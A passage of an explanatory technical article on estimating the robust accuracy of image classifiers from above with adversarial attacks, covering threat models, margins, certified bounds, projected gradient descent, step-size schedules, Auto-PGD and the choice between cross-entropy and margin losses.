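# Estimating robust accuracy from above with adversarial attacks: projected gradient descent, restarts, margin losses and output-diversified starts

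## Robust accuracy and why an attack can only bound it from above

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every alteration that a stated rule allows, whereas ordinary accuracy counts only the unaltered inputs. Image classifiers with high ordinary accuracy often mislabel altered pictures that look unchanged to a person, so their robust accuracy can be much lower. An adversarial example is an altered input that the rule allows and the classifier gets wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such inputs to Biggio and colleagues, who evaded support vector machines and neural networks, and to Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

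Random noise is a poor way to look for these failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Evaluators therefore search for the worst allowed input, usually by following gradients, and they call the search an attack. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust at that input, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a failure, so the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

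### The classifier and the threat model

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and computes one score per class. These scores are called logits, written z₁(x) to z_C(x) for C classes, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. It usually also converts the logits to probabilities, but this preserves their order and so never changes the prediction.

The threat model states what the adversary may do. Carlini and colleagues include the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge in it, and they point out that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. In the usual setting the goal is any wrong label at all. The capability is a set S(x) of images that the adversary may put in place of x. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the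 original by more than ε. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, intersect this ball with the set of valid images, since a pixel cannot be brighter than white:

S(x) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel value j }

The result is a box, in which each pixel value can vary within its own interval independently of the others. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) tests classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, at ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 may then move anywhere between 92 and 108, and a value of 250 only between 242 and 255. An ℓ2 threat model instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can use as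 much of the limit as a small change to many.

Carlini and colleagues concede that sets like these match real threats poorly. They argue that a model that fails on these sets will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, and that a precise set at least makes the question answerable. A robust accuracy figure cannot be interpreted without its norm and ε. An attack that uses perturbations outside the stated set may reveal something useful about the model, but it does not refute the original claim.

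The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those that assume full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box attacks as those that assume minimal or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Gradient attacks normally need white-box access because they differentiate a loss through the network's weights back to the pixels. Access affects how well the search goes but not robust accuracy itself, which depends only on whether each S(x) contains an image that the classifier gets wrong. An evaluator who wants a tight bound therefore has good reason to use all the available information.

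### Margin and robust accuracy

Let y be the true class of x. The margin at an allowed image x′ is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit:

m(x′) = z_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} z_i(x′)

Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −0.5 for "ship". The margin is 0.9. If a perturbation moves the first two logits to 3.5 and 3.6, the margin falls to −0.1 and the classifier answers "dog". What matters for robustness is the smallest value that the margin takes anywhere in the allowed set:

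m*(x) = min of m(x′) over all x′ in S(x)

An input is robust exactly when m*(x) > 0. If the minimum margin is positive, the true class is strictly ahead at every allowed image. If it is zero or negative, the true class is not ahead at the allowed image where the margin is smallest. This treats a tie as a failure, but definitions differ on ties. Tjeng and colleagues count an image as adversarial only if a rival logit is strictly larger than the true class's, which leaves exact ties open. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) requires every rival logit to stay strictly below the true class's, which makes the condition m*(x) > 0 exact.

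Robust accuracy is the average of this yes-or-no condition over the n test images:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · (number of test images xᵢ with m*(xᵢ) > 0)

The unaltered image belongs to its own allowed set, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong has a negative minimum margin and counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore never exceeds ordinary accuracy. Brau and colleagues call a classifier robust at a point if its prediction stays the same nearby, whether or not it is right, and add the requirement of correctness when they define robust accuracy. They define robust accuracy over the whole data distribution, while *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines it on a finite test set. The bounds below concern the finite version. Applying the result to new images adds sampling error, with a standard error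 of about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%.

### The three-part inequality

An attack on x returns the most damaging image it found, x̂. Since x̂ lies in S(x), and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member,

m*(x) ≤ m(x̂).

If m(x̂) is negative, m*(x) is negative too, and x̂ is a witness to the failure, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on it once. If m(x̂) is positive, the inequality only gives m*(x) a positive upper bound, so m*(x) could still have either sign. The attack has found no failure, but this doesn't show that none exists.

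A verifier approaches from the other side. It computes a number L(x) that is guaranteed not to exceed m*(x), typically by reasoning about a set that contains every output the network can produce on S(x). A positive L(x) proves the input robust. A negative L(x) proves nothing, because the true minimum may lie well above it. Putting the two together gives, for each image,

L(x) ≤ m*(x) ≤ m(x̂).

Every image with a positive L(x) is robust, and every robust image survives the attack. Counting the images in each group and dividing by n turns this into a statement about the whole test set:

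**certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack estimate**

Certified accuracy is the share of images with a proof of robustness, and the attack estimate is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. A stronger attack can only lower this estimate towards the true robust accuracy.

Tjeng and colleagues could measure how much an attack overestimates robust accuracy on a few small networks, because their verifier determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within the allowed radius. One of the networks was a robustly trained convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a radius of ε = 0.4. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, the network labelled 60.78% of the test images correctly, but its exact robust accuracy was 51.02%. PGD therefore missed an allowed adversarial example for nearly one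 image in ten. On a network of the same architecture at ε = 0.1, the gap was only 0.27 points. Better tuning would probably have found some of the missed examples at the larger radius, but nothing in the attack's output showed that they existed.

The right-hand inequality holds only if every adversarial example the evaluator counts is allowed. If x̂ exceeds ε or contains a pixel value of 1.02, m(x̂) no longer bounds m*(x), and the reported figure can drop below the true robust accuracy. Even small tolerances matter. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions of this annual contest accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 competition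 checks each submitted input against the original input set with no tolerance.

### An example with ten images

Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test images correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. An attack finds allowed adversarial examples for four of the nine. The evaluator passes the remaining five to a verifier, which proves three of them robust and reaches no conclusion on the other two.

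| Images | Unaltered image | Attack | Verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | not needed | not needed | not robust |
| 4 | right | adversarial example found | not needed | not robust |
| 3 | right | nothing found | proof found | robust |
| 2 | right | nothing found | no proof | unresolved |

The attack estimate is 5/10 = 50% and the certified accuracy is 3/10 = 30%. Robust accuracy lies between them, so with ten images it can only be 30%, 40% or 50%. All these accuracies are fractions of the full ten images. Dividing the five images that survived the attack by the nine that the classifier originally got right would give 56%, which instead measures resistance among correctly classified images.

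The two unresolved inputs account for the whole gap. An adversarial example for one of them would lower the attack estimate to 40%, and a proof that one is robust would raise the certified accuracy to 40%. Given enough time, a complete verifier would resolve both, because it returns either a proof or an adversarial example for every input. Under a time limit, it also leaves some inputs unresolved, as Tjeng and colleagues note.

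A network can resist every perturbation in the set even when a particular verifier cannot prove it, so the lack of a proof does not show that the network is weak. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows how much certified accuracy can depend on the verifier. The paper reports results for a small MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 with interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks a range for every unit in the network and needs little compute. Three verifiers gave valid but very different lower bounds on this network's robust accuracy. IBP itself certified 89.32% of the test images. CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds, certified 34.74%, and the convex adversarial polytope certified 2.23%.

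Unresolved inputs are common enough to build benchmarks from. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the proposers used two small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255. They removed the test images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, as well as those that a basic verifier could easily prove robust, then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

### Why papers seem to state the bounds backwards

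Some papers describe attacks as giving lower bounds because they measure loss or error instead of accuracy. Gowal and colleagues write that a suboptimal attack yields a lower bound on the adversarial risk, meaning the average worst-case loss, and add that for classification this is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues report adversarial error, which is one minus robust accuracy, and so list their PGD results under "lower bound". In the ten-image example, the adversarial error is at least 50%, from the attack, and at most 70%, from the verifier.

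| Quantity | An attack gives | A verifier gives |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin over the allowed set | upper bound | lower bound |
| Robust accuracy | upper bound | lower bound |
| Maximum loss over the allowed set | lower bound | upper bound |
| Adversarial error | lower bound | upper bound |

Papers also use the term "robust accuracy" for different quantities. Many use it for attack estimates, while *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses it for the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, and warns that a loose verifier undercounts robust inputs. It is therefore safest to check whether an attack or a verifier produced the reported numbers.

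### Why nobody simply computes the minimum

Both bounds are needed because m*(x) is hard to compute, and the difficulty comes from the network's non-linear units. A ReLU, the most common kind, passes a positive input through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to compute. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a solver may in the worst case have to check a linear problem for each.

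No known shortcut avoids this in general. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst-case perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard when the allowed set is a box, as the ℓ∞ set above is. Approximation is also hard, at least under the ℓ1 norm. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest adversarial change. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows under a standard complexity assumption that randomly perturbing every weight does not make exact verification efficient for all networks.

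These are worst-case results, and individual networks can be much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs but different training. In one, about 121 ReLUs per image could switch state within the allowed set, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. In the other, about 546 could, and it took 136 seconds. Size still makes verification harder eventually. The 2026 competition included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but set only 18 verification problems for it, with a total time budget of six hours. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

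## Projected gradient descent: the step, the projection and the step size

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the allowed set for an image with a low margin. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. It then shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and projects the image back onto the allowed set if the shift has taken it outside. The loss is a smooth surrogate for misclassification, which is a yes-or-no outcome. Most of the results below use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the true class. Despite its name, the method performs gradient ascent, because it increases the loss.

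### The algorithm

The version below follows Gowal and colleagues' general procedure. It uses an ℓ∞ threat model of radius ε, a step size α and K steps.

1. Choose a starting point x⁽⁰⁾ in the allowed set S(x), either the unaltered image or a random point around it.
2. Run the classifier on the current image x⁽ᵏ⁾ and differentiate the surrogate loss with respect to the pixel values, leaving the network's weights alone. The result is the gradient g, with one number for each pixel value.
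3. Take a signed step to u = x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(g). A pixel value rises by α where g is positive, falls by α where g is negative, and stays put where g is zero.
4. Project u onto the ball. Any value below xⱼ − ε becomes xⱼ − ε, and any value above xⱼ + ε becomes xⱼ + ε.
5. Clip to valid pixels. Any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1. This gives x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.
6. Classify x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If the label is wrong, stop and return the image as an adversarial example.
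7. Otherwise go back to line 2, until K steps have passed without success.

The test in line 6 belongs inside the loop because the path can enter a region of misclassified images and then leave it. An implementation that checks only the last image would miss such a failure and report an attack estimate that is too high. The test adds almost no computation, since line 2 already needs the same run of the classifier, and stopping early saves a great deal. Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve defended models with steps of ε/4. On each model, PGD took a median of two or three steps to break the images it could break. They found that the PGD implementations in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) did not check for success at each step and always ran the maximum number of steps. A high maximum is still of some use, because a few images can be broken only after thousands of steps.

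PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. FGSM takes a single signed step of size ε from the unaltered image. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, that step would reach the maximum over the ball. Kurakin and colleagues later took several smaller steps. Madry and colleagues (2018) added a random starting point, named the attack PGD, and trained networks on the images it found.

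The extra steps matter because the gradient changes as the image moves. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, recorded the accuracy of a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network after each step of PGD at ε = 8/255. Accuracy was 65.51% after one signed step, 52.80% after two and 46.74% after three. After seven it was 43.19%, only 0.24 points lower than after six.

### Two steps by hand

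Take an image with two pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.98), and let ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02. The first value can then range from 0.47 to 0.53, and the second from 0.95 to 1.00. Suppose the gradient has the signs (−, +) at both steps.

| Stage | Image |
|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.98) |
| First signed step, already inside the allowed set | (0.48, 1.00) |
| Second signed step | (0.46, 1.02) |
| After projection onto the ball | (0.47, 1.01) |
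| After clipping to valid pixels | (0.47, 1.00) |

The attack has reached a corner of the box. If the signs stay the same, every further step leads straight back to this corner.

Under ℓ∞ the order of projection and clipping makes no difference, and a program can do both at once by clipping each pixel value to its allowed interval. Under ℓ2 the projection scales a perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. Clipping afterwards keeps the perturbation within this limit, since it only moves pixel values closer to the originals.

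### Signs, raw gradients, momentum and Adam

Line 3 uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the ball limits the change in each pixel value separately. Over a short step, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gⱼdⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient entry for pixel value j and dⱼ is the change in that value. If each dⱼ can be at most α in size, the sum is largest when every pixel value moves by the full α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. This signed step raises the loss by about α times the sum of |gⱼ|.

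The same argument gives different steps for other norms. Under ℓ2, the best short step is the gradient divided by its length, so pixels with larger gradients change more. For ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a step that changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients, then projects the image back onto the ℓ1 ball.

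Yang and colleagues compared signed and raw gradient steps under ℓ∞, tuning the step size separately for each. After seven steps, accuracy was 43.19% with the sign and 44.54% without it. The signed steps had pushed 86.9% of the pixel values to the edge of their intervals. The raw steps had pushed only 59.1% that far, and had barely moved many of the others.

Clipping turned out to cause part of the trouble with raw gradients. Yang and colleagues changed the attack to store an unclipped perturbation, which can grow well beyond ε. The attack computes the gradient at the clipped image but adds it to the stored perturbation, so a pixel that earlier gradients pushed far in one direction needs equally strong gradients to bring it back. This variant reached 42.88% with only 70.6% of the values at the edge, so a high share at the edge cannot fully explain the sign's success. Across 19 combinations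 of model and radius on three datasets, the variant never did worse on average than signed PGD, but its largest advantage was 1.15 points. These attacks used seven steps, and the advantage could shrink with more steps.

Momentum adds part of the previous movement to each new step, which damps the back-and-forth that arises when the gradient keeps changing sign. Adam, an optimiser used mostly to train networks, combines momentum with a separate scale for each pixel value by dividing a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Its first step is almost exactly a signed step, but later a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less than one whose gradient is steady.

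Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size. The sign was sometimes more efficient, for example on networks with sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large inputs. They usually start tuning from these settings:

- Adam as the optimiser
- a step size of 0.1, divided by ten after half the steps and again after three quarters
- the margin loss (the negative of the margin) as the surrogate

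With 100 steps and pixels between 0 and 1, the step size is 0.1 for the first 50 steps, 0.01 for the next 25 and 0.001 for the last 25. At ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the early steps can move a pixel from one end of its allowed interval to the other, and the late ones make fine adjustments. Gowal and colleagues stress that these values are a starting point and need tuning for each model. They recommend tuning with a single run per image, then using the remaining computing time for restarts, which are runs from new starting points. Tuned this way, ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' public MNIST model to 88.21% at ε = 0.3, which would have ranked first on that model's leaderboard. Gowal and colleagues also report that the common recipe of signed steps, cross-entropy and a constant step size of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over the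 previous year.

### Fixed steps and the early plateau

Many evaluations still use a constant step size. *DRIFT* (2025) takes 40 steps of ε/10, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps of ε/4 and describes this as consistent with common protocols. Both settings allow a pixel to move at least 4ε in total, twice the 2ε needed to cross its interval.

A step that is too small can weaken PGD. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports an earlier experiment on cybersecurity classifiers for tabular data in which PGD, with a step size of 0.01, surprisingly did worse than FGSM, the method it is meant to refine. In a follow-up that varied the step size, PGD was weakest at 0.01, became steadily stronger as the step grew, and overtook FGSM once the step reached 0.05.

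A step that is too large can instead make the attack jump back and forth across a maximum without reaching it. In the two-pixel example, suppose the loss peaks when the first pixel is at 0.475. With α = 0.02, the pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.48 and then to 0.46, which the projection changes to 0.47. The peak is now above the pixel's value, so the next step moves it to 0.49, and the one after that returns it to 0.47. The pixel keeps alternating between these two values and never reaches the peak, however many steps the attack runs. A step of 0.005 from 0.47 would reach it exactly.

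*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains why constant signed steps have no guarantee of converging, even on a simple concave function. A signed step is an ordinary gradient step with a separate step size, α/|gⱼ|, for each pixel value j. Near a maximum the gradient shrinks, so this step size grows, whereas the usual convergence proofs require it to decrease.

Doldo and colleagues observed the alternation directly. Plain PGD with a fixed step and no momentum always takes the same step from the same image, so once it returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same loop. They stored a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stopped the attack when one recurred. On a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, one run fell into a loop of two images after 845 steps and another into a loop of four after 934. Loops came much sooner on other models, with a median below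 50 steps on some. A looping run will find nothing more, but this does not prove that the image is robust.

With a fixed step, extra iterations therefore lower the estimate of robust accuracy very little. Doldo and colleagues attacked seven CIFAR models with budgets of both 500 and 1,000 steps. The estimate was identical at both budgets for four models. For the Carmon model, it fell from 62.02% to 62.01%, a difference of one image in 10,000. It fell by 0.08 and 0.09 percentage points for the other two, the models on which PGD seldom entered a loop.

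Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on robust models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off at a suboptimal value after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which did not give better results in the end. PGD with 1,000 iterations may therefore be hardly any stronger than PGD with 100, and the iteration count alone is a poor guide to how tight the resulting upper bound on robust accuracy is.

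### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the evaluator does not have to choose a step size. The attack starts with large steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress stalls. The evaluator sets only N, the total number of iterations.

Each iteration combines a new signed step with the previous movement. Write P for projection onto the ball followed by clipping to valid pixels. Then

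z = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(g) )

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

The momentum coefficient of 0.75 is the weight on the new step, and the previous movement gets the remaining 0.25. If a pixel value has just risen by 0.01 and the new step would lower it by 0.02, it falls by 0.0125. The first iteration has no previous movement, so it is an ordinary PGD step. Under ℓ2, the normalised gradient replaces the sign of the gradient.

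The step size α starts at 2ε, the full width of a pixel's interval. A signed step of this size from any point in the ball moves each pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its interval, so at first z is normally a corner of the box. The momentum term keeps the attack from moving the whole distance to z.

Auto-PGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. With N = 100 the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one the algorithm halves α if either of two conditions holds:

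- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, for example, the first condition holds if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition catches a run that cycles. Such a run might make four small gains, lose them all in one large drop and start again, so that 80% of its steps raise the loss but there is no overall gain.

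Each time the attack halves the step size α, it continues from the image with the highest loss found so far. A smaller step searches a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best image. With eight checkpoints, α can shrink from 2ε to ε/128.

The checkpoints scale with N, so a long run differs from a short one early on. With N = 1,000, the step stays at 2ε for at least 220 iterations. Croce and Hein found that the loss rises more slowly in longer runs but ends up higher. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 100 iterations gives a weaker attack than setting N = 100 from the start.

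### Auto-PGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six were PGD with and without momentum, each with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower attack estimate than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. This comparison is demanding because the best fixed setting varied between models, so an evaluator would have had to run all six to find it. The fixed-step attack that was most often the best of the six used momentum and a step of ε/4. Its attack estimate averaged 54.84% over the 43 models, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD.

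A single step size can do much worse on individual models than its average suggests. The table gives attack estimates of robust accuracy, in per cent, for five CIFAR-10 models from the comparison: those by Carmon, Shafahi, Mustafa, Chan, and Kim and Wang. The fixed-step columns are for PGD without momentum.

| Model | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.01 | 61.86 | 63.15 | 61.47 |
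| Shafahi | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 | 43.30 |
| Mustafa | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Chan | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 | 1.90 |
| Kim and Wang | 59.16 | 58.24 | 51.29 | 54.80 |

The choice of step size hardly matters for the Carmon model. On the Mustafa model, a step of ε/10 overstates robustness by at least 12 points. A step of 2ε works on the Mustafa model but is the worst choice for the Chan model. Auto-PGD comes close to the best column on four of the five models without tuning.

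The Kim and Wang model is typical of the cases where Auto-PGD does worse. In most of them, the extreme step of 2ε works best, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. They suggest that with such large steps PGD behaves like an informed random search. Both figures for this model are poor estimates of its robust accuracy, since AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that includes Auto-PGD with a different loss, lowered the estimate to 34.22%.

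Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is the stronger method. On five of the seven CIFAR models they tested, plain PGD with steps of ε/4 gave a lower estimate of robust accuracy than Auto-PGD, by as much as 11 points. But their Auto-PGD figures are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's earlier ones. For the Carmon model, the two papers nearly agree on fixed-step PGD, at 62.02% and 61.86%, but for Auto-PGD Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% and Croce and Hein 61.47%. Both used cross-entropy, the same radius and five runs of 100 iterations. The discrepancy seems more likely to come from a difference in how the attack was set up than from a weakness that the original tests missed, so the large gaps are poor evidence against Auto-PGD.

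Their objection to the original comparison is more convincing. Fixed-step PGD wastes some of its computation in loops, and would compete better if it moved to a new random start as soon as it entered one. When Doldo and colleagues tried this, the attack's estimate of robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points, which would narrow the average gap between the methods but might not close it. They also show that fixed steps can be adequate. On five ImageNet models, all but one of the PGD estimates were within one point of those from the AutoAttack ensemble.

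### Newer step rules

Later work has mostly changed the direction of the step. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept Auto-PGD's checkpoints and halving conditions but replaced the gradient with a conjugate gradient direction. This direction is the current gradient plus a multiple of the previous search direction, where the multiple depends on how much the gradient has just changed. With the margin loss, their attack had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on all but one of 64 defended models. The gains were small. Over five runs on 17 CIFAR-100 models, its success rate was 0.22 to 1.01 points higher than Auto-PGD's on 16 models and 0.21 points lower on the other. The time saved may matter more, since one run matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of all the models, with almost the same computation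 per iteration.

The 2026 method of Tao and colleagues gives each pixel value its own step-size multiplier, which can fall during the attack but never rise, and divides the overall step by the square root of the iteration number. They prove that if the loss is concave over the ball, the loss at the average of the images visited approaches the maximum at a rate of 1/√T after T iterations. A network's loss need not be concave there, but they argue that the assumption is mild because the ball is small.

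Their experiments concern transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial images on one model and tries them on another. In one test, repeated signed steps fooled the second model 37.1% of the time after two iterations but only 15.5% after twenty. The success rate of a white-box attack that keeps every success cannot fall with more iterations, so this result is weak evidence about the error in a robust accuracy estimate. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also replaces the sign, using a scale for each pixel built from accumulated momentum, and its main aim is also transfer.

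Neither proposal appears to have changed how researchers estimate robust accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still presents Auto-PGD as the fix for the faults of fixed-step PGD and uses the accuracy left after an attack as its main measure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also uses Auto-PGD, but cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time, on the grounds that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early. The first checkpoint therefore comes earlier, at iteration 9. The paper also omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and estimates that the two changes together give scores about 0.5% above those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models.

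## Choosing the loss: cross-entropy, margin and targeted losses

The surrogate loss affects which images PGD finds adversarial examples for. With a poor loss, the attack estimate is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can be tens of percentage points too high.

### Cross-entropy and its gradient

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pᵢ = e^{zᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{zⱼ}. In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is therefore

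CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^{zⱼ}

Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ.

The probabilities sum to one, so p_y − 1 equals minus the sum of the other probabilities, and the gradient can also take the form

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y).

A step along this gradient raises the wrong classes' logits relative to the true class's, weighting each wrong class by its current probability. For the picture with logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −0.5 for "ship", the probabilities are 0.706, 0.287 and 0.007, so the attack works almost entirely by narrowing the gap between "dog" and "cat".

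Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, but the predicted label also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose the classifier gives one allowed image probabilities of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), with the true class first, and another (0.45, 0.55, 0.00). It labels the first correctly and the second incorrectly, yet cross-entropy is 1.08 on the first and only 0.80 on the second. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first image and miss the adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two input values and perturbations of length up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at the perturbation (0, 0.8), where the classifier is still right, while a search based on the margin reaches about (0.57, 0.57), where it is wrong.

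When a classifier has a random component, it helps for an attack to drive confidence in the true class low, because a narrow misclassification may disappear the next time the classifier runs. Croce and Hein tested nine such cases, and cross-entropy gave the lowest estimate of robust accuracy of any single attack in all of them.

### How confident models defeat cross-entropy

Multiplying a network's logits by a constant changes the cross-entropy, although adding the same number to each logit does not. Multiplying them by ten, for example, leaves every prediction and the robust accuracy unchanged but moves the probabilities much closer to 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, this would do little harm to an attack with signed steps, because even a tiny gradient entry has a sign. But computers round, and most networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits.

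If an image's true-class logit is 20 higher than the second-highest logit, and all the others are much lower, the second class's probability is about e⁻²⁰, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The true class's probability is about 1 minus this, but the closest single-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer stores exactly 1. The coefficient p_y − 1 then becomes zero, and the true class's logit contributes nothing to the gradient.

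| Gap to the nearest rival | Rival's exact probability | Computed coefficient of ∇z_y | Computed coefficient of the rival's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 20, the attack still moves, but it can move in the wrong direction. Suppose raising a pixel value lowers the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1. Raising it narrows the gap, so the attack should do that. But the computed gradient contains only the rival's term, which is negative, so the signed step lowers the pixel value.

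At a gap of 110, the rival's probability is smaller than the smallest positive number that single precision can represent, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Every coefficient underflows to zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, the image stays at its starting point for all 100 steps. A restart helps only if its starting point has a much smaller gap. If the softmax runs in half precision, the true-class term becomes zero at a gap of about 8, and every coefficient underflows at about 17.

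Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes no prediction, and for each divisor attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits was enough to make the estimate far more accurate.

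In their results on the full test set, the model labels 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. With cross-entropy, six versions of fixed-step PGD and Auto-PGD all gave a robust accuracy estimate of 78.94%, so changing the step size did not help. With the margin loss, fixed-step PGD lowered the estimate to 40.21%, which means the cross-entropy estimate was at least 38.73 points too high.

### The margin loss

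The margin loss is the negative of the margin:

L = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

Many papers call the margin loss the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, whose *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) compared seven surrogate losses, some computed from logits and some from probabilities. According to Gowal and colleagues, the first was cross-entropy and the sixth was closely related to the margin loss. A loss of this type worked best in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

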